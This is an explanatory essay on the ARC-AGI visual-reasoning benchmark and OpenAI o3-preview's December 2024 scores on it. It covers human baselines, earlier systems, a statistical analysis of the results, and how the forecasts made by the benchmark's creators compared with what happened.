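# OpenAI o3's score on ARC-AGI and the end of a slow-progress trend

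## The ARC puzzles and their flat years, 2019 to 2024

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in November 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. "AGI" was added to the name later and stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with something like the breadth of human ability. The original is now called ARC-AGI-1, because two harder versions followed, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

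Most people find the original puzzles easy, but computers struggled with them for more than four years, and large language models hardly scored at all even as they improved fast at nearly everything else. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times the computation. By early 2026 the best systems solved more than 96% of the puzzles, as Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). How surprising o3's jump was depends on which earlier scores had been flat, and accounts often mix the scores of language models working unaided with those of systems built specially for the ARC contests.

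### One small puzzle

Each puzzle, or task, starts with a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average. A grid is a rectangle of between 1×1 and 30×30 cells, each in one of ten colours. In every pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then sees one more input grid, or occasionally two or three, and must build the matching output, including choosing its height and width. A single wrong cell makes an attempt fail. Chollet allowed three attempts, to allow for ambiguous puzzles and accidental errors, but the contests and leaderboards now allow two. A system's score is the share of tasks it solves.

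Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, have run the contests since 2024 through an organisation called ARC Prize. Its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a task small enough to work through in words. All the grids are two cells by two. In the first example, the top left cell has colour 1 and the other three are blank, and all four cells of the output have colour 1. In the second, only the bottom left cell is coloured, with a 4, and the output is four 4s. The third has a 6 in the bottom left cell and an output of four 6s. The test input has an 8 in the bottom right cell and three blank cells.

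The answer is four cells of colour 8, and hardly anyone needs to think about it. But none of the examples contained colour 8, and none had its coloured cell in the right-hand column. A table of colours memorised from the examples therefore fails, and so does the rule "a coloured cell on the left spreads over the grid", although it fits all three examples. The solver has to find the rule that also works on the new grid. Most ARC puzzles are much harder than this. In one from Chollet's paper, a diagonal line grows until it meets a red obstacle and then bounces off. In another, the solver has to count several kinds of shape and return the most common.

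### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet objected that AI research measured skill, which developers can give a system without giving it general ability. A chess program may beat the world champion because its builders supplied enough chess knowledge or practice games, yet be unable to learn anything else. We can reasonably infer general ability from a person's skill at chess, since nobody is born knowing the game, but we cannot infer it from a machine's. Chollet therefore proposed to define a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Roughly, this is how much skill the system gains on unfamiliar tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, the amount of practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that practice.

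The formal version separates the learner from what it learns. An "intelligent system" works on a task and produces a "skill program", a fixed procedure for that task, and the evaluation then runs only the skill program, on new situations. For a video game, the intelligent system would be the whole training procedure, and the skill program would be the finished network that plays. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that produces better skill programs is more intelligent. *PotARCin* (2026), a later study of the same puzzles, describes the few example pairs in ARC as the practice and the rule that the solver infers from them as the skill.

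Each puzzle is unique, and the ones used for scoring are kept hidden from developers as well as their systems, because a developer who had seen a puzzle could solve it and write the solution into the program. Chollet limited the knowledge the puzzles require to what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the expectations that people seem to have from birth or soon after: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small collections can be counted, and that shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. Their format resembles that of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s.

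Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns efficiency, but the ARC score only counts solved puzzles. ARC controls for practice only by giving few examples and keeping the test puzzles secret, so a system that trained on a million similar puzzles, or spent thousands of dollars of computation on each one, is scored by the same rule as a child solving them by hand. Chollet called his claims about what a successful solver would imply "highly speculative", acknowledged that ARC might be vulnerable to "unintelligent shortcuts", and planned public contests partly to find such weaknesses.

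### The sets of puzzles and the human scores

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* lists four sets of puzzles in the benchmark. The public training set and the public evaluation set hold 400 puzzles each, and anyone can download both with their answers. Scores on the private evaluation set of 100 puzzles decided the contests of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In mid-2024 the organisers added a semi-private set of another 100 puzzles for testing commercial models. These models run on their makers' computers, so testing them means sending the puzzles there, and the organisers did not want to expose the private set that way.

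These sets are not equally hard, so a score of 40% on one is not the same achievement as 40% on another. People find the public evaluation set harder than the training set, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the private set has generally turned out harder still. It also estimates that the contests gave out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, each of which leaked a little information to the contestants.

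*Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) was the first proper study of how well people do on the puzzles. It recruited 95 workers online, who tried ten puzzles each. The largest study on the original puzzles is *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which gave 1,729 online workers five puzzles each, drawn at random from one or the other of the two public sets.

| Study | People | Puzzles | Average score |
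|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 95 online workers | 40 from the public training set | 83.8% in three attempts |
| LeGris and colleagues | 783 online workers | public training set | 72.6% in two attempts, 76.2% in three |
| LeGris and colleagues | 946 online workers | public evaluation set | 60.2% in two attempts, 64.2% in three |
| Chollet and colleagues | two early testers | private puzzles | 97% and 98%, one score each |

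The 85% often quoted as "human level" is primarily a prize threshold, since the 2024 ARC Prize contest offered $600,000 for a system that passed it. The closest measured figure is the 83.8% of Johnson and colleagues, which is based on 40 of the easier puzzles, none with an output larger than 15 by 15 cells. The 98% figure comes both from the score of the better of two early testers and from LeGris and colleagues, who found that at least one person solved 790 of the 800 public puzzles (98.8%) when about ten people had tried each. The second result shows that nearly every puzzle can be solved by someone, but the average person does not score 98%. Vahdati and colleagues quote a human score of 77% for the public evaluation set, which looks like a mistake, since it is about what LeGris and colleagues found on the easier training set.

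The low averages also need some caution. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 for taking part, plus $1 if one randomly chosen answer was right, so participants had little reason to double-check their answers. About a quarter of the people who worked on the evaluation set left before finishing. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all. By these figures, a system that scored 70% would beat a typical paid participant but do much worse than a careful tester, so "human level" on ARC is a wide range that includes 85%.

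### Language models on their own: from 0% to 5%

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised body of material. After that, the weights stay fixed and are the same for every user.

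The simplest way to test a language model on ARC is direct prompting, in which the tester types in the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and takes the model's reply as its answer. With this method, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, its GPT-4 scored near zero, and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet and colleagues note that developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 over the same years.

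Other tests of direct prompting also produced low scores, though these varied a good deal and depended heavily on the choice of puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reported that the best results from several groups on parts of ARC were 10 to 12%. In the tests in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 solved 59 of the 400 training puzzles (15%) on its first attempt, but only 15 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles (4%). A small version of GPT-3 solved one training puzzle and two evaluation puzzles.

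Models were given the puzzles as rows of digits, while people see them as pictures, but this difference does not explain the models' low scores, at least not for the models of 2023. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on 48 very simple puzzles in the ARC style. GPT-4 solved 69% of them as text, while the related model GPT-4V, which accepts images, solved about 25% of them as pictures. People solved 95%.

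LeGris and colleagues list a leaderboard entry from the summer of 2024 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, solved 20.7% of a sample of 150 public evaluation puzzles in two attempts, with minimal prompting. These puzzles are easier than the hidden ones, and their answers had been online since 2019, so they may have been in the model's pretraining data. Still, the curve looks flatter if it ends with GPT-4o than if it ends with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

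The models on this curve all answered more or less at once. A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each extra token takes computation, so a long chain of thought uses more test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. Developers can train this skill by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, an automatic check marks the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful chains of thought more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has had a lot of this training and writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early example and o3 was its successor, and neither is part of the curve from 0% to 5%.

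### Systems built for the contests: from 20% to 55.5%

The second curve shows scores on the private set. In 2020, the winner of the first ARC contest, on the data science platform Kaggle, scored about 20%. By early 2024, after two further contests, the best score was 33% or 34%. In November 2024 the team MindsAI reached 55.5%, but the prize went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%, because MindsAI did not publish its code. Systems in the 2024 contest had to run with limited computing power and no internet connection, so they could not call GPT-4o, and their scores reflect the progress of specialised and fairly small systems. Three methods account for most of that progress.

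The winning entry of 2020 used brute-force program search. Its author wrote a set of basic grid operations by hand, such as moving an object, measuring a grid or counting cells, and the system tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into its output. It then ran that combination on the test input. A two-step program that finds the non-blank colour and fills the grid with it would solve the small puzzle above. Chollet had sketched a similar solver in 2019, which would also learn which pieces are worth reusing. The number of combinations grows quickly with program length, since 100 operations give 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones. The search also can't find a rule that needs an operation missing from the set. Even so, brute force solved more puzzles than the winning score suggests. When Chollet and colleagues pooled the 2020 entries, they found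 that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one entry, mostly through variations on this search.

Some systems use a language model to guess a puzzle's rule. They show the model the puzzle and prompt it for a short program, usually in Python, that carries out the rule. They run the program on the example pairs, discard it if any output is wrong, and prompt the model again. The model proposes plausible programs instead of every possible one, and the check against the examples is exact, so many wrong programs do little harm as long as a good one turns up. Ryan Greenblatt's mid-2024 entry generated about 8,000 programs per puzzle with GPT-4o, which scored 5% on its own. This method did best outside the main contest, on a secondary leaderboard that allows internet access and more computation and uses the semi-private set. Jeremy Berman led that leaderboard in December 2024 with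 53.6%, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). His system had a language model write programs and then revise the most promising ones.

MindsAI and the ARChitects relied on test-time training, which changes the model for every puzzle. Each team first fine-tuned a language model on many artificial ARC-like puzzles. For each new puzzle, the system then trains the model a little further on that puzzle's example pairs. Three pairs are too few for training, so the system makes more by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping the colours. It can also hide the output of one pair and train the model to produce it from the others. It discards the adjusted weights before starting the next puzzle. By ARC Prize's figures, a leading model fine-tuned on millions of artificial puzzles scores about 10%, while Jack Cole, who led MindsAI, reached 34% by also training at test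 time.

### Two straight lines

If scores had kept rising from early 2024 at the average rate of the previous four years, directly prompted models would have reached 85% in 2088 and contest systems in 2040. Directly prompted models had gained 5 points in that time, or 1.25 points a year, so the remaining 80 points would have taken 64 years. Contest systems had gone from 20% to 33%, or 3.25 points a year, so the remaining 52 points would have taken 16 years.

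A straight line is a poor model of a score that must stay between 0% and 100%. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and levels off near the top. Such a curve drawn through the contest scores of 20% and 33% takes a little over 14 more years to reach 85%, so changing the shape makes little difference.

The choice of end points makes far more difference. If the first curve ends with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20.7%, a score on easier puzzles, the forecast falls from 64 years to about 12. The second forecast can grow instead. Mitchell and colleagues note that the two best programs of 2020 together solved 31% of the private puzzles, and that this was still the record in late 2023. A line from 31% in 2020 to 33% in early 2024 rises half a point a year, which gives a forecast of another 104 years. Counting the 2020 winner alone gives 16 years,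 so the forecast is too sensitive to the starting point to be reliable.

In the autumn of 2024, the ARC Prize home page carried the line "AGI progress has stalled", which was how Chollet and Knoop interpreted the flat years. By then, contest scores were already rising faster. The top score gained more than 20 percentage points between early 2024 and November, compared with 13 in the previous four years. The o3 preview passed 85% in December.

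## What o3 scored in December 2024

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, the last day of its "12 Days of OpenAI" series of daily announcements. At OpenAI's invitation, ARC Prize presented the model's ARC scores in person beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The model tested never went on sale. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize now calls the December model o3-preview.

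### The test

ARC Prize ran o3-preview on the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* notes that the private set could not be used because the model ran only on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI chose two settings for the tests, one with 6 samples per puzzle and one with 1,024. A sample is one complete attempt with its own chain of thought and answer.

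The prompt was short. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize quoted its instruction as "Find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid", and Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI said the score did not come from clever prompting. Both remarks appear in *o3 oh my*, a blog post that collects reactions to the announcement. In the same post, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese calls ARC "strongly guaranteed to be uncontaminated". That claim is too strong for the semi-private set. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) warn in *ARC Prize 2024* that its puzzles may leak, and ARC Prize had already sent them to OpenAI to test GPT-4o and o1-preview, the first public version of o1.

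ARC Prize published the prompt and o3-preview's answers from the larger run. OpenAI said it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, but gave no details. OpenAI never released o3-preview, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

### Four scores

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 | 1.3 minutes |
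| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 | 13.8 minutes |
| 400 public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 | not given |
| 400 public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 | not given |

On the semi-private set, o3 used about 55,800 tokens per sample in the smaller setting (33.5 million tokens over 600 samples) and about 55,700 in the larger one (5.7 billion over 102,400 samples). The larger setting used about 170 times as many tokens because it ran more samples, not longer ones. The time per puzzle rose only about tenfold, so OpenAI must have run many of the samples in parallel.

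The token totals for the public set are less consistent. At 46,000 tokens per sample, the larger run should have used about 19 billion tokens, but ARC Prize lists 9.5 billion. Drawing more samples from the same model on the same puzzles should not halve their length. Perhaps the run drew fewer than 1,024 samples on many puzzles, or one of the totals is wrong. There is no sign in either set that the extra compute made the samples longer.

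o3-preview did better on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones, by 7 points in the smaller setting and 4 in the larger. Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than 10 points as a sign that a system has overfitted, meaning that it has adapted to the published puzzles in particular. By that rule o3-preview passes, while the program that won the 2020 contest fails badly, with 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private one. Even with 1,024 samples, o3-preview failed about 34 of the 400 public puzzles, which ARC Prize describes as straightforward for people.

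### From 1,024 samples to one answer

The rules allow two answers per test grid, so the 6 or 1,024 samples had to be reduced to at most two. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize said how. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) argues that the system probably used a majority vote, submitting the grid that most samples agreed on. OpenAI had used votes over 64 samples for some of its published o1 results, and o1 pro, the more expensive version of o1, reportedly picks the most common of several parallel answers. *State of the art*, a set of notes on ARC methods, leaves open a more complicated method, in which the model reads all the samples and chooses.

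Voting among more samples could explain the gain from 75.7% to 87.5%. Suppose o3-preview finds the right grid in one sample in ten, and no single wrong grid appears in more than one in twenty. With 6 samples, the right grid has a 47% chance of appearing. With 1,024 samples, it appears about 100 times and the most common wrong grid at most about 50 times, so the vote nearly always picks the right one. But if two wrong grids are each more common than the right one, more samples make failure more likely.

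This is why voting eventually stops helping. OpenAI's Noam Brown (2026) puts that point below 100 samples in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides. Liu, in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a write-up of the lecture, explains that samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes and that the most common answer is not always right. If the same holds on ARC, most of the 12-point gain may have come from roughly the first hundred samples. ARC Prize reported no results for sample counts between 6 and 1,024, so the point where the curve flattened is unknown.

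### Earlier systems on the same 100 puzzles

All scores below are on the semi-private set. Most are from Chollet and colleagues. The o1 scores are from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), and the 2020 program's score is from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | direct prompting | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | direct prompting | 14% |
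| 2020 contest winner | brute-force program search | 17% |
| o1-preview | direct prompting | 18% |
| o1 | direct prompting, at low, medium and high reasoning effort | 20.5%, 31%, 35% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | GPT-4o writes thousands of programs per puzzle | 43% |
| Team from MIT and Cornell | test-time training, after 400,000 artificial puzzles | 47.5% |
| Jeremy Berman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes and revises up to 500 programs per puzzle | 53.6% |
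| o3-preview | 6 samples | 75.7% |
| o3-preview | 1,024 samples | 87.5% |

The jump from 5% to 75.7% looks less sudden in the table, where o1 falls between the two scores. Interconnects quotes a list by Mike Knoop that also puts o1 pro at about 50%. That list needs careful reading, because its 21% for o1-preview is a public-set score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 21.2% on the public set and 18% on the semi-private one. Still, the rise from 18% to 75.7% took only about three months.

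The comparison with directly prompted models is also somewhat uneven, because GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview answered once, while o3-preview had at least six samples to combine. Berman's system is a fairer comparison because it also used a lot of computation on each puzzle. Its ARC-specific software raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 14% to 53.6%, while o3-preview scored 22 points higher with a plain prompt. ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of contest systems could score 81% on the private set, but no single entry came near that.

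### How much a score on 100 puzzles can tell

A test of 100 puzzles is small, so the scores have a wide margin of error. If the puzzles are treated as a random sample of those the makers might have written, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* puzzles is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 75.7% on 100 puzzles, this is √(0.757 × 0.243 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about two standard errors either way, from 67% to 84%. For 87.5%, the standard error is 3.3 points and the interval is 81% to 94%. The formula is only approximate here, since puzzles with several test grids can presumably earn partial credit, which would explain why 75.7% of 100 is not a whole number.

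o3-preview's lead over every earlier system is still several times its standard error. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For o3-preview's 75.7% and Berman's 53.6%, that is 6.6 points, and the 22-point lead is more than three times as large. The lead over o1's 35% is more than six times its standard error. If anything, these standard errors are too large, because all the systems faced the same puzzles and a hard set would have lowered every score.

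The gain from more samples is probably real too, since chance is unlikely to have produced it on both sets of puzzles. The gain was 11.8 points on the semi-private set, with a standard error of 5.4, and 8.7 points on the public set, with a standard error of 2.3. The public set has four times as many puzzles.

The semi-private score of 87.5% does not establish that o3-preview passed the 85% prize threshold. It is less than one standard error above 85%, so a system whose true rate was 83% could easily have got the same score. The 91.5% on the public set is well above the threshold, but those puzzles and their answers were public. Further down the table, the scores do not reliably rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2020 program and o1-preview, or separate Berman from the team from MIT and Cornell.

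The best comparison with people uses the public evaluation set, where o3-preview scored 82.8%. That is far above the 60.2% that online workers averaged in two attempts in the study by LeGris and colleagues.

None of these error bars allow for leaked puzzles or for the model's training on the public training set.

### How o3-preview worked

On the day of the announcement, Chollet suggested, in what he labelled as speculation, that o3 searched over possible chains of thought in the manner of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. AlphaZero looks at several possible next moves, judges how promising each one is, and spends most of its effort on the best lines, returning to others when those fail. For a puzzle, the moves would be steps of reasoning, and a second model, the evaluator, would score the unfinished chains. Chollet thought this explained why one puzzle could take tens of millions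 of tokens.

The token counts can be explained without tree search. In the larger setting, o3-preview used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, but these were split across 1,024 samples of about 56,000 tokens each, and a model can write that many in one unbroken chain. Each sample was about two and a half times as long as the 22,000 tokens that o1 used per puzzle at high effort. Interconnects made a similar calculation at the time and concluded that there was no evidence of tree search beyond hearsay, and that the simplest explanation was o1's method on a larger scale.

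OpenAI's staff had said the same. McAleese called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and attributed o3's strength to more of that training, as The Decoder also reported in *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI interprets a graph from OpenAI as showing that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1 in this stage of training, though the graph is about the o3 that OpenAI released, not o3-preview.

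The most detailed evidence is in an OpenAI paper from 2025. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares early versions of o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For o1-ioi, the researchers designed a selection procedure by hand. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and the procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs and ranked the groups, partly with a learned scoring function. This was an evaluator of sorts, but it judged finished programs and did not steer the reasoning. For o3, the researchers dropped this procedure, drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most compute. o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi had scored 213 under the same limit of 50 submissions.

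The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning alone. In training, o3 learned strategies that the researchers had previously engineered by hand. On some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check the output of its fast program. This evidence is about programming and bears only indirectly on the ARC run. But it would be strange for OpenAI to have built a special search for grid puzzles when its researchers were reporting that o3 did better without one at programming, where answers are easier to check.

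Outside evidence supports this, at least for weaker models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method for R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without any worked examples from people. ARC Prize measured it at 14%, close to the 15.8% of DeepSeek's R1, which did have such examples, and not far below o1 at low effort. Chollet had also supposed that o3 depended on chains of thought written and labelled by human experts. R1-Zero shows that a reasoning model can do without them, but not that the same method can reach o3's 75.7%.

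ARC Prize was slow to drop the idea that OpenAI's reasoning models used search. In September 2024 it suspected that o1 did. By January 2025 it listed o1 as using no search but still put "search + sampling" beside o3-preview, while admitting that this was speculation. In April 2025 it found that the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, well above the roughly 30% at which other models with a single chain of thought had levelled off, and it wondered again whether o3 used a special sampling technique. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains the behaviour of commercial reasoning models without a separate search algorithm. It treats the chain of thought itself as a program in ordinary language, which the model extends, checks and corrects as it writes.

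OpenAI's account therefore stands. o3-preview was a language model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning and run many times on each puzzle. OpenAI has still not published how it combined the samples, and an evaluator could have helped choose among finished answers. Brown's slides from 2026 likewise describe two ways to use test-time compute, longer chains of thought and more samples in parallel, with o1 working for seconds and o3 for minutes. Chollet was right that solving an unfamiliar puzzle involves trying out rules and discarding the ones that fail. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, o3-preview did this within each chain of thought, where it could propose a rule, test it on the example grids and start again.

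## The creators' view: language models had stalled, and o3 was a new kind of system

Chollet and Knoop spent most of 2024 arguing that language models could not do what o3-preview did that December. After the score came in, they kept that argument and held that o3 was a new kind of system, with the ability language models lacked. Chollet had described this ability months earlier, in enough detail to compare with what happened, which is a reason not to dismiss their view as an excuse.

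### Storing patterns and fetching them

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both men in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* in June 2024, on the day they launched the ARC Prize contest. Chollet described a language model as a huge store of small programs, each a rule that turns one kind of input into a suitable output, such as the steps for adding two numbers. In his account, pretraining fills the store, and a prompt works like a database query, so the model finds the best-fitting program and applies it. Chollet later called this "memorize, fetch, apply".

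A model has a limited number of weights, so it has to compress its store of programs rather than keep a plain list of answers. It does this by building new programs out of pieces of old ones, which lets it handle cases slightly different from its training data. Chollet accepted that this is real generalization, but only of a local kind. A bigger model trained on more text stores more programs, so it becomes more skilled and scores higher on any benchmark whose questions resemble that text. By this account, it gets no better at adapting, which would require writing a program that isn't in the store.

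Chollet's favourite example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed with nine, even though nine is no harder for anyone who understands the cipher.

Patel objected that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. Chollet replied that the model had probably found a suitable template in its training data. The weak point of his account is that nobody can list what a model has stored, so a sceptic can attribute almost any success to a stored template.

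Chollet used ARC to get around this difficulty. The puzzles have short rules that require only knowledge small children have, so a model that could write even simple new programs should solve them. Chollet pointed out that language models fine-tuned on some ARC puzzles did well on small variations of them, so the grids were not too hard to read. His account therefore made the risky prediction that pretrained models would keep scoring near the bottom on ARC however large they grew.

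Chollet sometimes overstated this case. In October 2024, in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), he told an online audience that a language model "cannot adapt to the slightest amount of novelty". But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already solved 14% of the semi-private puzzles. Chollet could fairly answer that some ARC puzzles are less novel than he intended, which he had admitted to Patel. That might explain a score of 14%, but it could hardly explain o3's 75.7%.

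### The forecasts of 2024

Patel asked whether the biggest language model might reach 80% within a year, and Chollet was "pretty skeptical". Knoop spoke about dates in *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, an interview that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital recorded two weeks into the contest. The table compares these and some later forecasts with the outcomes.

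| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Chollet doubts that a language model will reach 80% within a year | o3-preview scored 75.7% and 87.5% six months later |
| Mid-2024 | Knoop had expected 85% to take at least three or four years | o3-preview passed 85% that December, outside the contest |
| Mid-2024 | Knoop thinks 50% is likely before the contest ends in November | The top contest score was 55.5% |
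| October 2024 | Knoop expects the solution from an outsider, not a commercial lab | OpenAI got there first |
| December 2024 | Chollet and colleagues expect every frontier system to use program synthesis or a related search within 12 to 24 months | All the major US labs had reasoning models within a year, which counts only if a chain of thought is a search |
| December 2024 | Chollet thinks o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | The released o3 scored no more than 3% at low and medium effort |

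Chollet was clearly wrong about the date. He had added a condition, that a high score would mean little if the developers had trained the model on millions of puzzles resembling ARC's. OpenAI did train o3-preview on ARC puzzles, but it mentioned only 300, which is 75% of the public training set. The organisers had published that set so that solvers could learn the format and basic concepts. Unless OpenAI also made large numbers of variations, which it has not said it did, o3-preview met Chollet's condition.

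A better technical defence of Knoop is that the forecast of three or four years concerned the grand prize, which o3-preview could not have entered because entries had to run offline on about $10 of computation. But the result did refute Knoop's reason for expecting a long wait, which was that nobody yet had the necessary idea. In early December, ARC Prize (2024) called the unclaimed prize strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". It was weak evidence even then, because the contest could reveal only methods that were cheap to run and that their inventors were willing to publish. Knoop had told Sequoia Capital that most of the big labs were privately working on new ideas, which should have been a reason to give the unclaimed prize less weight.

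Their misjudgement of o1 was more serious, because they had studied it. In September 2024, ARC Prize wrote that o1's chains of thought improved generalization by letting the model combine stored pieces in several steps, but that it was still fitting a curve to its training data and would struggle with puzzles that needed new reasoning. In October, Knoop called o1's gain in generalization the biggest in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019, then listed o1 among the systems that "can't beat ARC". o3 appears to have been o1's method with more reinforcement learning. The creators had identified the method that mattered by September, but did not expect it to improve so quickly.

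### The claimed stall and the price of blind sampling

Chollet and colleagues published the original version of *ARC Prize 2024* on 9 December 2024, eleven days before OpenAI announced o3. They wrote that progress towards general intelligence had stalled from 2020 to early 2024, when AI systems grew and memorised more data but their generality stayed "roughly static". At the same time, ARC Prize declared the stall over and credited two systems from the summer and autumn, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof and o1. So by the time o3 was tested, the creators no longer expected progress to stay flat.

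The creators' evidence for the stall was ARC itself, including the slow rise in contest scores. But Knoop had also found that fewer than one in ten of the AI researchers he met in the San Francisco area had heard of the benchmark, so lack of interest could explain the slow rise as well as lack of progress could. Lack of interest is a weaker explanation for the language models' low scores, because anyone can test a new model by typing in the puzzles.

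Ryan Greenblatt's program-writing system had reached 43% on ARC, and its accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. Chollet and colleagues also estimated in the report that scaling up this method to reach 85%, and so beat ARC, would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

The figure of 100 million programs per puzzle can be roughly checked. ARC Prize's analysis of o1 gives 2,048 programs per puzzle for Greenblatt's score, while Knoop spoke of 8,000. Getting from either number to 100 million takes 14 to 16 doublings, so each doubling would have to add about three points to make up the missing 42. That extrapolates far beyond Greenblatt's data, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

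Even so, a rough token count helps show how different o3-preview was. If each program took only 100 tokens, sampling 100 million programs from GPT-4o would take 10 billion tokens per puzzle. o3-preview scored 87.5% in its larger setting with about 57 million tokens per puzzle, less than a hundredth as many. Its run was very expensive, but blind sampling from GPT-4o would probably have cost far more.

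### What Chollet changed in December

"All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote on the day of the announcement. ARC Prize has edited the post several times since, but the software developer Willison (2024) copied the passage that same day, so the sentence was in the original version.

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and advised readers to expect such systems to compete with human work within a fairly short time. His view of earlier models did not change. He argued in the ARC Prize post that more compute spent on GPT-4 could not have produced these scores, because adapting to something new requires both a stock of reusable programs and a way to recombine them into a new program for the task at hand. In his account, language models already had plenty of reusable programs, and the o series added the ability to recombine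 them.

Chollet also acknowledged that o3 did not match the design he had been recommending. He had expected programs in computer code, which a system can test by running them on the example grids. But o3's programs were chains of thought in ordinary language, so a model had to judge them, and Chollet thought it might judge badly on unfamiliar material.

In the June interview, Patel asked Chollet whether a model that solved ARC at 80% would put us on track for AGI. Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", but said that such a system would be a milestone and not AGI in itself. He said much the same in December, so the interview does not support critics who sometimes accuse him of moving the goalposts by adding that o3 was not AGI.

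### Testing the claim with GPT-4.5 and R1

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a good test of the claim that more pretraining would not have been enough, because it was much larger than its predecessors and had no reasoning training. According to The Decoder, Chollet cited its ARC score of about 10% as evidence that scaling up pretraining does not produce flexible intelligence. A getAbstract summary reports that Chollet said models had grown 50,000-fold since 2019, while scores rose from 0% to about 10%. The 50,000 figure is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of its recent models.

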